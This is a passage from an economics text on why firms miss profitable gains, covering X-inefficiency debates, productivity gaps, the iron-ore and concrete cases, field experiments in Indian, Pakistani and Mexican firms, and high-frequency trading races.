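Much of his evidence came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sent advisers to factories in Asia and the Middle East. The advisers rearranged machines, improved the flow of materials or tied pay to output, without spending on new equipment. Labor costs per unit fell by 5% at a cigarette factory in Thailand, 29% at a smithy in Burma and 43% at a refrigerator assembly plant in Israel. In three Pakistani textile mills, one year's savings were about 20 times the mission's cost for that year. In 600 consulting jobs at British firms where results could be measured, the average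 return was about 200% of the consultants' fees.

These are savings on particular operations, but they can be large relative to profit. Suppose a factory has sales of $1,000,000 and costs of $900,000, and one department accounts for a tenth of the costs. Cutting that department's costs by 25% would save $22,500 a year and raise profit by 22.5%.

The factories were not a random sample. Leibenstein (1982) recalled that he began the project because he had a research assistant with time to spare, and that they read reports by consultants and aid teams that economists normally ignored. Advisers have reason to write up their successes. Leibenstein also compared savings in individual factories with losses for whole economies, and he admitted that the factories might be atypical.

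### Stigler's reply

George Stigler answered in 1976 that much of this waste is output of another kind. Suppose a clerk processes 80 invoices a day and could manage 100, but would go home exhausted. An economist who counts only invoices would measure a 20% shortfall and leave out the clerk's more tolerable day, which is also output. If the owner would have to raise the clerk's pay by as much as the extra 20 invoices are worth, the shortfall is not waste.

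Stigler's other explanation was missing knowledge. Managers who have never heard of a better factory layout lack information, and information costs money to get, just as steel does. Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, summarized this argument as the claim that X-efficiency is an illusion and the real subject is ignorance and mistakes.

Neither Leibenstein nor Stigler had decisive evidence about X-inefficiency. In *Retrospectives*, a history of the idea, Perelman (2011) observed that Leibenstein had offered only "spotty evidence" and that Stigler had not disproved X-inefficiency. The economist Roger Frantz agreed about Stigler.

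Some evidence could separate the explanations, though. If missing knowledge is the problem, a firm should improve when someone supplies it and should not slip back. But when ILO advisers returned to factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found some had gone back to their old methods. Other managers had seen a new method work in one part of the plant and never tried it in the rest. Ignorance can't explain this, but a preference for an easy life might, if the new methods were tiring to supervise.

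If the waste is actually leisure, someone must be enjoying that leisure. Leibenstein described research from the First World War and later that found workers often produced more in an eight-hour day than in a ten-hour one. Firms that kept the longer day were both losing output and depriving their workers of leisure. They could have learned this by trying a shorter day in one workshop, but governments paid for most of the research, and the shorter day came mainly through unions and legislation.

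The distinction matters for small margins because waste that everyone knows about and nobody enjoys is stronger evidence than leisure or ignorance against the idea that agents take every available gain.

### Gaps within narrow industries

Later economists could compare thousands of factories at once, using total factor productivity, or output relative to all measured inputs taken together. The usual measure is

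A = Y / (Nᵃ × Mᵇ × Kᶜ),

where Y is output, N is hours of labor, M is materials and K is capital. The exponents are usually each input's share of revenue. If two factories use the same inputs and one makes twice as much, its A is twice as high.

Chad Syverson found in 2004 that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In 2009 Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow reported ratios of about five to one for China and India.

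Errors in the data account for some of the measured productivity gap. If a manager forgets to report a tenth of the hours worked, the plant looks more productive than it is. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and random errors produce a quarter of its measured variance, the true American ratio would be about 1.76 instead of 1.92. Klenow and two coauthors later estimated that errors explained much of the apparent gap in American data.

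Market power can inflate the measured gap too, because most researchers know a plant's revenue but not how much it produced. Two concrete plants might each produce 1,000 cubic yards with the same inputs. If one has no rival nearby and charges 10% more, it will look 10% more productive.

Hsieh and Klenow used a revenue-based measure because they wanted to know whether labor and capital were in the right firms. They calculated that allocating these inputs across firms as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. No single firm could capture that gain. A small, efficient Indian factory that can't get a loan to expand has not overlooked anything, so these figures are poor evidence of misoptimization.

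Productivity gaps last for years. In American data, a plant typically keeps 60–80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. A plant that starts 20% above average would still be 12–16% above it a year later and roughly 2–7% above after five years. Random measurement errors make leads seem to fade faster than they do.

Even a real and lasting productivity gap between two plants doesn't show how much the less productive one could gain, because it may not be able to match its rival's location or hire its rival's gifted manager. A sudden improvement at a plant with the same site and much the same workforce is better evidence of the gains that were available.

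### Iron ore on the Great Lakes

For nearly a century, iron mines in Minnesota and a few other places near the Great Lakes supplied the region's steelmakers without foreign competition. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, explains that shipping costs protected them. A Brazilian producer gained by sending ore to Chicago instead of Europe only if the Chicago price was higher than

European price + (shipping to Chicago − shipping to Europe).

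By 1994 figures, local mines could charge up to 38.03 + (24.35 − 6.50) = $55.88 a ton, 47% more than the European price, before Brazilian ore became a threat.

Steel production then fell sharply in Europe and North America, and Brazilian ore producers had to accept much lower prices in Europe. In Chicago, their ore would have cost over 20% more than local ore in the late 1970s, but over 20% less by the early 1980s. Mine owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and shut the others temporarily while they considered closing them for good.

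Output per hour in Minnesota's mines hardly changed during the 1970s, then rose by 121.5% from 1980 to 1987. In Canada, where Schmitz had figures for all inputs, total factor productivity fell for the first two years of the crisis, but by 1989 it was 48% higher than in 1981. By then, a ton of ore took about a third less labor, materials and equipment (1/1.48 ≈ 0.68). At the old prices, that saving would have been worth about a third of a mine's revenue.

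Selection explains little of the productivity gains. Schmitz split Minnesota's gain into improvements within mines, shifts of work toward better mines, and closures. Closures accounted for at most 7% of the gain, and improvements within mines accounted for at least 73%. New technology also explains little, since investment was at a record low relative to output. In Canada, changes in the age and education of the workforce made only a small difference.

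Work practices changed most. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to replace a fuse or a wiper blade, or tighten a bolt. They had to call a repair worker, who could do only the tasks in one of nearly 30 job categories. While they waited, the machine sat idle, and trucks and furnaces elsewhere in the mine kept burning fuel. At Minntac, Minnesota's largest mine, managers estimated that for every five operators allowed to do simple repairs, they would need two fewer repair workers. Repair work there fell from 50–55% of all hours to about 28%.

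Anyone at the mine could see this waste without statistical analysis, because machines stood idle. Stigler might have answered that the miners valued the rest. Schmitz thought this was at most a small part of the explanation, because a rule could give workers breaks without wasting fuel and machinery.

He suggested instead that the people involved could not agree on how to divide the savings or did not trust one another to keep an agreement. Suppose new rules would save a mine $10 million a year but eliminate 100 repair workers' jobs. The owners could pay each of those workers $50,000 a year and still be $5 million a year better off. But the workers would have to believe that the payments would continue, and the owners that the local town would not tax the savings away.

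Before the crisis, the mines' high prices benefited the towns, which collected a tax of about 10% of a mine's value, and the union, which won good pay for its members. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss 2013) describes the surplus as divided between the companies and the unions. Local competition didn't help, because the new mine a steel company opened in the late 1970s had essentially the same union contract and taxes as the others. This illustrates Winter's point that selection can't favor a better firm if none exists.

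The mines therefore left large gains untaken for years, until their survival was at stake. The severity of the threat seems to have mattered. American steelmakers also had a terrible decade, but nobody doubted that their industry would survive in some form. Steelmakers' output per hour rose by 63% from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore, even though steelmakers adopted far more new technology.

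But a threat to survival was not strictly necessary. In 1986 new owners of the Robe River mine in Australia, which was not in crisis, abruptly abolished similar rules. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut several times. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. Any Australian owner willing to have that fight could have made the same gain, yet no other mine in the country followed for many years.

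### Managers shielded from takeovers

Managers also risk losing their jobs when another company buys theirs. In the late 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003) to see what managers do when that risk falls. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare the factories of newly protected companies with other factories in the same place, which a local recession would also affect.

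Protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Their managers seem to have preferred to avoid difficult decisions, at the shareholders' expense, rather than build empires, which would have meant opening more plants. This is an agency problem, and Stigler could fairly have said that the managers got a quiet life in return for the lost profit.

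Later researchers doubted that the laws changed much, partly because a company's board could already adopt a "poison pill", which makes a takeover very expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. In 2018 Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry pointed out that a law's effect also depended on court rulings and other laws already in force, and that some companies had lobbied for their own protection. When they accounted for this, the conclusions of nine earlier studies based on such laws changed substantially. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result is therefore weaker evidence than the iron ore case, where the change in competition was large and came from outside the industry.

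### Concrete: better plants or fewer bad ones?

The iron ore evidence comes from one industry during one crisis. Concrete plants can be compared across hundreds of local markets, because concrete starts to harden as soon as a truck is loaded and can be delivered only to nearby construction sites. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, used American census data from 1982, 1987 and 1992. The census recorded output in cubic yards, so a plant that charged more because it had no rivals would not look more productive.

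Plants in more competitive markets were more productive. Either competition made plants better or it closed the bad ones, and we can't tell which from the average alone. Suppose five plants have productivity of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If competition closes the worst plant, the average rises from 100 to 105. If it makes every plant 5% better, the average also rises to 105. We can distinguish the two cases by the best plant, whose productivity stays at 120 in the first and rises to 126 in the second.

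Backus therefore looked at the whole range of plants to see whether the productivity difference came mainly from the least productive ones, as it would if competition worked only by closing unproductive plants. He also modeled each plant's decision to close, to correct for plants missing from the data, and checked whether more productive plants won a larger share of sales in competitive markets. All three tests pointed to changes within plants, and none showed stronger selection in more competitive markets.

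This result is quite hard to reconcile with selection theories, because about a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, which gave selection plenty of opportunity to work. Unproductive plants did close more often, as earlier research had found, but any increase in those closures in competitive markets was too small to explain the difference in productivity. It is less clear what the plants did differently. Backus found some signs that plants in competitive markets specialized more and put more into management, which would fit the link between management scores and productivity.

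### Car dealers and the wrong bonus contract

Changes in the iron mines required many people's agreement, but a car dealer can choose a bonus contract alone. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, studied the American dealers of a large car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. Each year a dealer could pay $40,000 for a contract with high bonuses, pay $20,000 for one with lower bonuses, or take neither.

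In 2018 and 2019 the expensive contract doubled both the bonuses and the fee. A dealer who earned $60,000 in bonuses on the cheap contract made $40,000 after the fee, and would have made $80,000 on the expensive one. A dealer who earned $10,000 in bonuses lost $10,000 on the cheap contract, and would have lost $20,000 on the expensive one. The cheap contract was therefore never the most profitable choice in those years, and the only reason to take it was to limit a possible loss.

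In 20% of cases, dealers who joined the program made a choice that turned out to be wrong, which cost the dealership an average of $18,453 a year. The most common mistake was taking the cheap contract when the expensive one would have paid more. The average mistake cost about 7% of the roughly $262,000 that the average participant earned from its contract after fees. Bonuses usually make up 15–20% of a dealership's gross profit, so the loss was very roughly 1% of gross profit. The share is probably larger for the dealers who made mistakes, since the largest dealers rarely did.

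Some of these choices were reasonable bets that went badly, because dealers had to choose before they knew the year's sales. But dealers could have predicted many of the mistakes in an afternoon with a spreadsheet, using the previous year's sales, which they all had. The typical dealer who lost $50,000–60,000 by taking the cheap contract would have had to expect sales to fall by over 27% to justify the choice, and sales fell that much in fewer than 5% of cases.

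Dealers were more likely to choose the better contract when the gain was larger. They nearly always chose the expensive contract when it was worth at least $100,000 more than the cheap one, but roughly half still chose it when the cheap one was better by about $20,000. Habit may play a part, since almost 89% of dealers who stayed in the program kept the same contract from one year to the next.

Mistakes were less common where competition was stronger. Dealers chose the wrong contract about 12% of the time in markets where the largest dealer had about 4% of sales, and about 23% of the time where the largest had 72%. Huffman and colleagues also followed individual dealers as their markets changed. One estimate from this test implies a mistake rate of about 16% under perfect competition and about 33% when a dealer faces a single competitor. Only two of the four measures of competition gave statistically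 clear results in this test, although the estimates for all four were in the same direction.

Huffman and colleagues concluded that competition works mostly by leading dealers to make better choices, as the incentive models of Hart and Schmidt allow, and only slightly by driving careless dealers out of business. If closures explained the relationship, it should weaken among dealers who stayed in business throughout, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers removed the 461 dealers who had left. Competition also had no clear effect on how many dealers left.

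Three years is a very short time for selection to work, as they acknowledge. At the growth rates used earlier, a dealer with 1% more profit than an equal-sized rival would take centuries to become twice as big. The study is better evidence that changes in behavior work quickly than that selection never works.

The reason competition helps is less certain. Huffman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that dealers with few rivals don't pay attention, and that a new competitor makes them start. Some dealers may also fear losses, or feel pressure from the manufacturer to take the expensive contract. Easier forecasting does not seem to be the reason, since a dealer's sales did not become more predictable when its competition increased.

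Even in the most competitive quarter of cases, dealers chose wrongly 17% of the time and lost about as much when they did.

### Smaller mistakes in recessions

Recessions put pressure on nearly every firm at once. Flynn and Sastry (2022), in *Attention Cycles*, estimated how many workers each American public company should have hired in each year from 1986 to 2018, given its productivity, its usual behavior and conditions in its industry. They treated any difference between this estimate and actual hiring as a mistake. When unemployment rose by five percentage points, the variance of these mistakes fell by 53%. The loss from a small mistake is roughly proportional to its square, so halving the variance roughly halves the average loss.

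A company may hire more people than the estimate suggests because it knows about a large order that the researchers can't see. But companies with larger measured mistakes had lower profits and stock returns, so at least some of the mistakes seem to be real. The results also held up when Flynn and Sastry checked whether hiring and firing costs, or trouble borrowing money, could explain them.

A mistake of a given size reduced a firm's profit by about as much in good years as in bad ones, but it lowered the firm's stock price more in bad years. Flynn and Sastry's explanation is that shareholders need the money more in a recession, which gives firms more reason to be careful. Suppose avoiding a $100 mistake takes $120 worth of managers' effort. In a boom the effort isn't worthwhile. But if shareholders in a recession value each dollar as much as $1.50 in a boom, avoiding the mistake is worth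 $150 to them, and the managers should make the effort.

On this account, firms leave some small gains untaken in good years because deciding carefully takes more effort than the gains are worth. The firms are still maximizing profit if that effort is counted. This explanation is harder to believe for the iron mines, where the gain was about a third of revenue and the waste was easy to see.

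## Field experiments inside firms

Economists can argue for decades over whether the waste in a mine or factory was worth removing, because a cost they can't see might explain it. Researchers can avoid much of this argument by running an experiment in which they give an improvement to randomly chosen firms. If there are enough firms, the chosen ones have the same hidden costs as the rest, on average, and resemble them in other ways too. If the chosen firms then earn more than the rest, the gain was available before the experiment.

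Researchers can also randomize help with one obstacle. If telling owners about a gain changes nothing, but offering a bonus to the employee who has to act on it changes what the firm does, the obstacle lay between the owners and their staff.

### Not knowing

In 2008 a team of economists hired an international consulting firm to work with 17 cotton-weaving companies near Mumbai. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes them as large, family-run businesses averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in sales. The consultants checked each plant for 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as regular machine maintenance. They spent a month diagnosing every plant in the experiment and gave its managers detailed recommendations. In the randomly chosen treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping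 managers carry out the recommendations.

The treatment plants adopted about 14 additional practices out of the 38, and the control plants adopted four or five. Output rose by 9.4% relative to the control firms, and total factor productivity by 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profit per plant roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000. If the ten or so extra practices contributed equally, each added about a tenth of the plant's original profit. This estimate is rough because some practices work only in combination.

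In every firm, the managing director was the largest shareholder and all the directors came from the same family. The people running the firms therefore received the extra profit, so an agency problem at the top can't explain the neglect. Cost doesn't explain it well either. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects the results of business experiments, reports that the consulting cost $75,000 per treatment plant at a reduced rate and would have cost a paying client around $250,000. The extra profit of $325,000 a year would have covered even the full price in about nine months.

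The owners could have learned some of this from their own records. Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants wrote down quality defects, but only 29% reviewed them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyze the records and act on them.

The original study, *Does Management Matter?* by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, concluded that lack of information was the main obstacle. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty, calls the evidence for this speculative. It also says that managers often had never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They did know about simple ones, such as measuring defects, but apparently didn't believe that these would raise profits.

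The control plants' behavior supports this distinction. Their managers also received the consultants' recommendations for free, but adopted only a third as many practices and typically left out the more complex ones. Many directors in the treatment firms were skeptical at first. They usually tried the easiest changes in one part of the factory and extended them once they saw results. So hearing about a gain was often not enough to make a firm take it. But the consultants provided labor as well as persuasion during their four extra months, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

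Competition had not removed the badly managed firms either. Bloom and colleagues think better-run firms could not take over their business because managers' time was limited. When the team returned in 2017, one treatment firm was closing because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over and the site was worth more as housing. The firm's management had little to do with the closure.

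People can also miss a gain after years of looking at the data that would reveal it. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers, who grow each crop from small cuttings called pods. In their theory, people can't pay attention to everything, so they choose which features of their work to watch and learn only about those. A farmer who assumes pod size is unimportant doesn't track it, so he never finds out the assumption is wrong.

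Suppose a farmer tries two spacings between pods and uses large and small pods equally often at each. A line of large pods earns $12, a line of small ones earns $10, and spacing makes no difference. If the farmer keeps track only of spacing, both spacings average $11, and the variation from line to line looks like luck. After another hundred harvests, the farmer would be surer of the $11 average but still wouldn't know that large pods earn $2 more.

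J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia* describes an experiment with 232 farmers in Bali. A survey showed that the farmers paid no attention to pod size, and trials suggested that their choice of size was especially far from the best one. Access to the trial data did not change what they did. They changed only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship between size and results. The farmers made their own decisions and kept the proceeds, so the case involves no agency problem. It also shows that a researcher can't assume a firm knows something just because the information is in its files.

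### Conflict inside the firm

Sialkot, Pakistan, makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. Most have 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutters were throwing away 20–24% of each sheet they used for pentagons. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, raising the number per sheet from about 250 to at least 272.

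For a typical firm, the saving in material was

6.8% less material per pentagon × 33% of material used for pentagons × 45% of costs spent on material ≈ 1% of total cost.

Atkin and colleagues then subtracted the cost of extra labor, cautiously assuming that cutting pentagons would take twice as long. That left a net saving of 0.8%. Profit margins in the industry are about 8%, so the median firm could raise its profit by about a tenth, or $413 a month. The die and related changes cost at most about $208 per cutter, which the median firm would recover in 43 days. An owner can check this first-order gain by counting the pentagons, which makes it one of the easiest to verify in these experiments.

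Firms could have found the design themselves. One of the researchers got the idea from a YouTube video of a Chinese factory, and the pattern turned out to be in a 1990 mathematics paper and on Wikipedia. But a local consultant whom the team had paid $4,125 to find an improvement found none.

In May 2012 the team gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, with a demonstration. They gave 18 others $300 in cash, the price of the die, to test whether lack of money was keeping firms from adopting it, and gave 79 firms nothing. The team expected the die to spread quickly and planned to study how other firms copied it. After 15 months, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

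The researchers asked firms why they had not adopted the die, and 10 of the 18 that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Over 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. In later tests, cutting a sheet of pentagons took about 27% longer with the new die. Pentagons take up about a third of cutting time, so a cutter would need about 9% longer per ball, and his hourly earnings would fall by about 8%. The owner would keep the whole saving in material.

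An owner could have solved this cheaply by raising cutters' pay. That pay is about 0.45% of the cost of a ball, so a 9% raise would add about 0.04% to costs, a twenty-fifth of what the die saves in material. One owner told the team that he was doing something like this and that it was "not a big deal". He was paying his cutter an extra 100 rupees (about $1) for the day.

Most owners did not do this, partly because they relied on their cutters to tell them whether the die was any good. In one firm, a cutter told the researchers privately he got 10 to 12 extra pieces from each sheet, then told the owner he got two to four. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot and counted 275 pieces. The firm later adopted the die.

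Atkin and colleagues built a model in which it is sensible for owners to trust cutters who have a reason to mislead them. Owners and cutters both want dies that speed up the work, and neither wants a slower die that saves nothing. They disagree only about dies that are slower but save material. If owners think such dies are rare, they do well on the whole to follow their cutters' advice, even though it misleads them about this one. An owner in the model may also know that a different pay contract would get cutters to tell the truth, but decide that introducing it would cost more than it is likely to gain. The firm then misses a tenth of its profit even though nobody in it has reasoned badly.

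To test whether pay was the obstacle, the researchers ran another experiment in September 2013 with the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still in business. They reminded every firm about the die. In 15 firms, chosen at random, they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each, for showing the owner that they could use the new pattern well.

Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the firms offered the bonus had adopted it, and none of the others had. With so few firms, luck is a serious possibility. If five of the 26 were going to adopt the die anyway, the chance that all five would be in the bonus group is about 2%. The reminder alone had no effect in that time, so the owners had probably not just forgotten about the die. Atkin and colleagues argue that the bonus did not work merely by covering the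 cost of switching, because a cost small enough for the bonus to matter would not have stopped so many firms.

The most enthusiastic user of the dies, one of the largest firms in the city, had received nothing from the researchers but bought 32 dies in 15 months. Unusually, it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so they lost little by working more slowly.

### Memory and trust

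A payments company in Mexico offered small businesses a gain that required only a short online form, whereas the soccer-ball firms had to change how people worked. The company supplies the businesses with card readers and charged them 3.5% or 3.75% of each card sale. In September 2020 it offered a random selection of them a fee of 3% or 2.75% for six months. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2025) report the results for 33,978 firms in *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?* In an earlier version, *Why Small Firms Fail to Adopt Profitable Opportunities*, Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2024) put the saving at 3% of profit for the median firm.

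Most businesses that accepted the offer said the form took one to five minutes. A shop that takes $2,000 a month by card and pays 0.75 percentage points less would save $90 over the six months, or at least $18 for each minute spent on the form. Nearly nine times out of ten, the message went to the owner, who would keep the money. Yet among firms that got the offer with no reminder or deadline, only 27.7% had accepted it after six months.

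A larger saving made little difference. The 2.75% fee saved firms a third to a half more than the 3% fee, depending on what they had paid before, but it raised acceptance by only 3.5 percentage points, from 25.9%. Even among the fifth of firms with the highest card sales, which stood to save the most money, only 29.1% accepted. If the effort of filling in the form had been the main obstacle, more of these firms should have accepted.

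A reminder on the seventh day raised acceptance by 15%, or about 4 percentage points on a base of 25.5%. Some owners had evidently meant to accept and forgotten. They also seem to have overestimated their memories. An owner who expects to forget should accept at once unless a reminder is coming. The company told some firms in advance that it would send a reminder, so fewer of them should have accepted on the first day, but they were just as likely to do so as firms that didn't know about it.

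Some firms also had a deadline, which should help people who procrastinate. The deadline raised acceptance by 8% among firms with below-median sales but had no effect on larger firms, so procrastination was probably not what kept those firms from accepting.

Announcing the reminder raised acceptance by a further 7%, or about 2 percentage points, even though the reminder was the same. Gertler and colleagues think the company gained trust by doing what it had said it would. In a survey of 471 firms, the announcement worked only on owners who generally distrusted advertised offers. In the company's records, it worked mainly on newer customers.

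Distrust can be a good reason for turning down an easy gain. Suppose an owner thinks the email has a 5% chance of being a scam that would cost $2,000. The expected value of accepting is then 0.95 × $90 − 0.05 × $2,000 = −$14.50, so the owner should ignore the email. An economist who knows that the offer is genuine would count this as a missed gain of $90. An owner who forgets to accept, by contrast, has failed to do something they wanted to do.

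### Missing measurement

The payments company had a similar problem. It did not know its most profitable fee because it did not know how much more its customers would use its card readers if it charged them less. In a 2019 trial, the researchers and the company had offered some customers a smaller fee cut, from 3.75% to 3.5%, and found a clear effect on card sales only among the quarter of customers with the highest sales. The company was still worried enough about losing money to limit the lower fee to six months.

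Firms that accepted the offer processed 42% more card sales through the company than they otherwise would have. Nearly a quarter of those asked about the effects said they had stopped charging customers extra for paying by card. Gertler and colleagues conclude that the lower fee raised the company's profit, since the company lost at most 27% of its revenue on the sales it would have handled anyway.

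The gain may be smaller than this sounds. For a firm whose fee fell from 3.75% to 2.75%, the company's revenue changes by a factor of

1.42 × 2.75 / 3.75 ≈ 1.04,

a rise of 4%. If handling a payment costs the company more than about 0.4% of its value, the extra sales would cost more than they brought in. The company does better on smaller fee cuts if they increase sales by as much. Still, it could only learn any of this by trying a different fee on some of its customers.

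Large companies with plenty of data can lack this kind of measurement too. The online marketplace eBay was paying search engines to show its advertisements. In experiments that Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published in 2015, the company stopped advertising on searches for its own name, and the free search results replaced about 99.5% of the lost clicks. Someone who searches for "eBay" is probably going there anyway. The advertisements had looked very profitable because people who clicked on them often bought something.

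For other searches, eBay switched off its advertisements in some American regions and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The estimated return on this spending was −63%, so each dollar brought back about 37 cents, although the margin of error was wide. New and occasional customers did respond to the advertisements, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway. The savings from advertising less would have gone to eBay's shareholders. The company had enormous amounts of sales data but lacked a comparison with places where it did not advertise. Technology companies now routinely run many such comparisons.

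Firms sometimes have measurements that they have not used to manage anyone. In 2020 Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe reported an eight-month experiment with 335 captains at Virgin Atlantic. Captains influence how much fuel a plane carries and burns, for example by deciding whether to taxi with an engine switched off, but the airline pays for the fuel. All the captains learned that the airline was measuring three of their fuel-saving practices. Some also received monthly feedback, some received personal targets as well, and some could earn donations to charity by meeting their targets.

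The captains saved about $5 million worth of fuel, and those with targets improved more than those who knew only that the airline was watching. But much of the saving came because all the captains, including the comparison group, improved once the measuring was announced. The evidence for this wider improvement is a comparison of flights before and after the announcement, which is weaker than a comparison between randomly chosen groups. The case also involves conflict inside the firm, since an airline that can't see what its captains do can't easily reward them for saving its money.

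### Once the obstacle is gone

If only an obstacle kept a firm from a gain, the firm should take the whole gain and keep it once the obstacle is removed. The Indian weaving firms provide the longest record. On average, the treatment plants used 25% of the 38 practices before the experiment, 60% in 2011 and 46% in 2017. The control plants used 28%, 40% and 32%. After adjusting for where each plant started, Bloom and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups in both 2011 and 2017. Before going back, the economists and consultants had each written down a forecast, and on average they predicted that the plants would drop more of the practices than they did.

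Plants kept the practices that had most directly improved quality and stock levels. At least ten plants began recording defects by type, clearing out old stock or maintaining machines before they broke, and none that adopted these practices gave them up. Plants were much more likely to stop displaying written procedures and holding daily meetings about defects.

The arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices that the treatment plants dropped after 2011. Another common reason was that directors had become busy with other things. Managers also dropped some practices because they decided these weren't worth the trouble, which is what a profit-maximizing firm should do with a bad idea. A firm can thus benefit from a practice for years and then lose it because one manager leaves.

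The benefits seem to have lasted. By 2017 the treatment firms ran about 51% more looms per employee than they would have without the consultants, although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 17 firms. The firms were reluctant to share financial data, so no one knows how much of the extra profit lasted.

The practices also spread from the treatment plants to other plants with the same owners, and by 2017 those other plants scored about as well as the treatment plants. Alchian's theory relies partly on firms copying successful rivals, but the practices hardly spread between companies in the experiment over eight years, even though they doubled profits. None of the control firms mentioned learning from the treatment firms.

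In Sialkot, eight of the 13 firms that were offered the bonus had still not adopted the die after six months. Five of the eight had declined to take part. At one of those five, the owner was willing but the cutter refused. He said that the owner would never pay him for the extra panels and that the money was not worth the trouble it would cause later. The one-time bonus could make it worthwhile for him to demonstrate the die, but it did not change his piece rate afterwards.

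In Mexico, the most successful combination, an announced reminder with a deadline, raised acceptance to only 31.8%. When the researchers asked the other owners why they had not accepted, the most common answers included running out of time and forgetting. Others thought the form would take too long or the offer was unimportant, which is closer to satisficing.

Even with help, firms usually took only part of these gains. The experiments mostly weakened the obstacles rather than removing them. An owner who is reminded of an offer, for example, can forget it again an hour later. The experiments therefore can't show how many firms would turn down a gain that they remembered, believed in and could take without opposition.

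### Which firms researchers can study

Most of these firms are small, and most are in poorer countries. The median business in the Mexican survey had three employees, and the median soccer-ball maker had about 25. One reason is that a $270 bonus can change what a small workshop in Pakistan does but would mean little to a multinational. The weaving companies were larger, with more employees than 99% of manufacturers in India or the United States, but even they were family businesses whose directors had to approve most changes themselves.

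Small firms are also less certain to have profit as their goal. Gertler and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that vegetable sellers in India were not trying to maximize profit. A large company is more likely to employ someone to read offers from suppliers or analyze defects, but it also has more people who can block a change or hide information from its owners. Both eBay and Virgin Atlantic missed gains worth millions of dollars.

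The choice of what to test probably matters as much as the choice of firm. Researchers look for gains they expect firms to have missed, and they have no reason to test one that every firm has already taken. The experiments show that firms can miss gains of 3%, 10% or even 100% of profit for reasons other than hidden costs, but not how often this happens, because the researchers didn't choose the opportunities at random.

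## Automated trading, testing and pricing

Some firms, by contrast, spend a great deal of money and effort on gains of about two pounds, or a fraction of a percent. Stock traders, large websites and gas stations with pricing software are the best-documented cases, and they help show what makes a small gain worth pursuing.

### Races for out-of-date prices

Suppose a trading firm is offering to sell shares at 500 pence when a jump in prices in Chicago raises their value to 502. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone can buy at 500 and make 2 pence a share, a trade economists call latency arbitrage. Several rivals see the news at almost the same moment and try to buy, while the seller tries to cancel. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds.

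Ordinary market records can't reveal these races because they show only the winner's trade. But the exchange also sends messages telling the losers that the shares have gone or that it is too late to cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used these failure messages to find the races. Their data, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained, covered the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

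Two messages counted as a race only if they arrived too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 millionths of a second to process a message, and the fastest firms needed another 29 to respond to the result. A gap of less than about 180 millionths therefore usually meant that both senders were reacting to the same news. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced one to four a day.

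The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average prize was about half a tick per share, a tick being the smallest step by which a price can move. That came to £1.85 a race, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later. But there were a lot of races:

71,493 races a day × £1.85 ≈ £132,000 a day.

This adds up to £33 million on one exchange over a year of about 250 trading days. British shares also trade elsewhere, and Aquilina and colleagues put the national total at about £60 million. They calculated that the prizes equalled 0.0042% of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million of shares traded. They then applied that rate to the roughly $114 trillion traded worldwide in 2018, which gives $4.8 billion. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly a race is defined, and it assumes that other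 countries' exchanges resemble London's.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and over 80% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of the FTSE 100 races, or about 11,400 a day. At the average prize of £1.95, those wins would be worth about £5.6 million a year, so each contributed about a three-millionth of the firm's yearly total.

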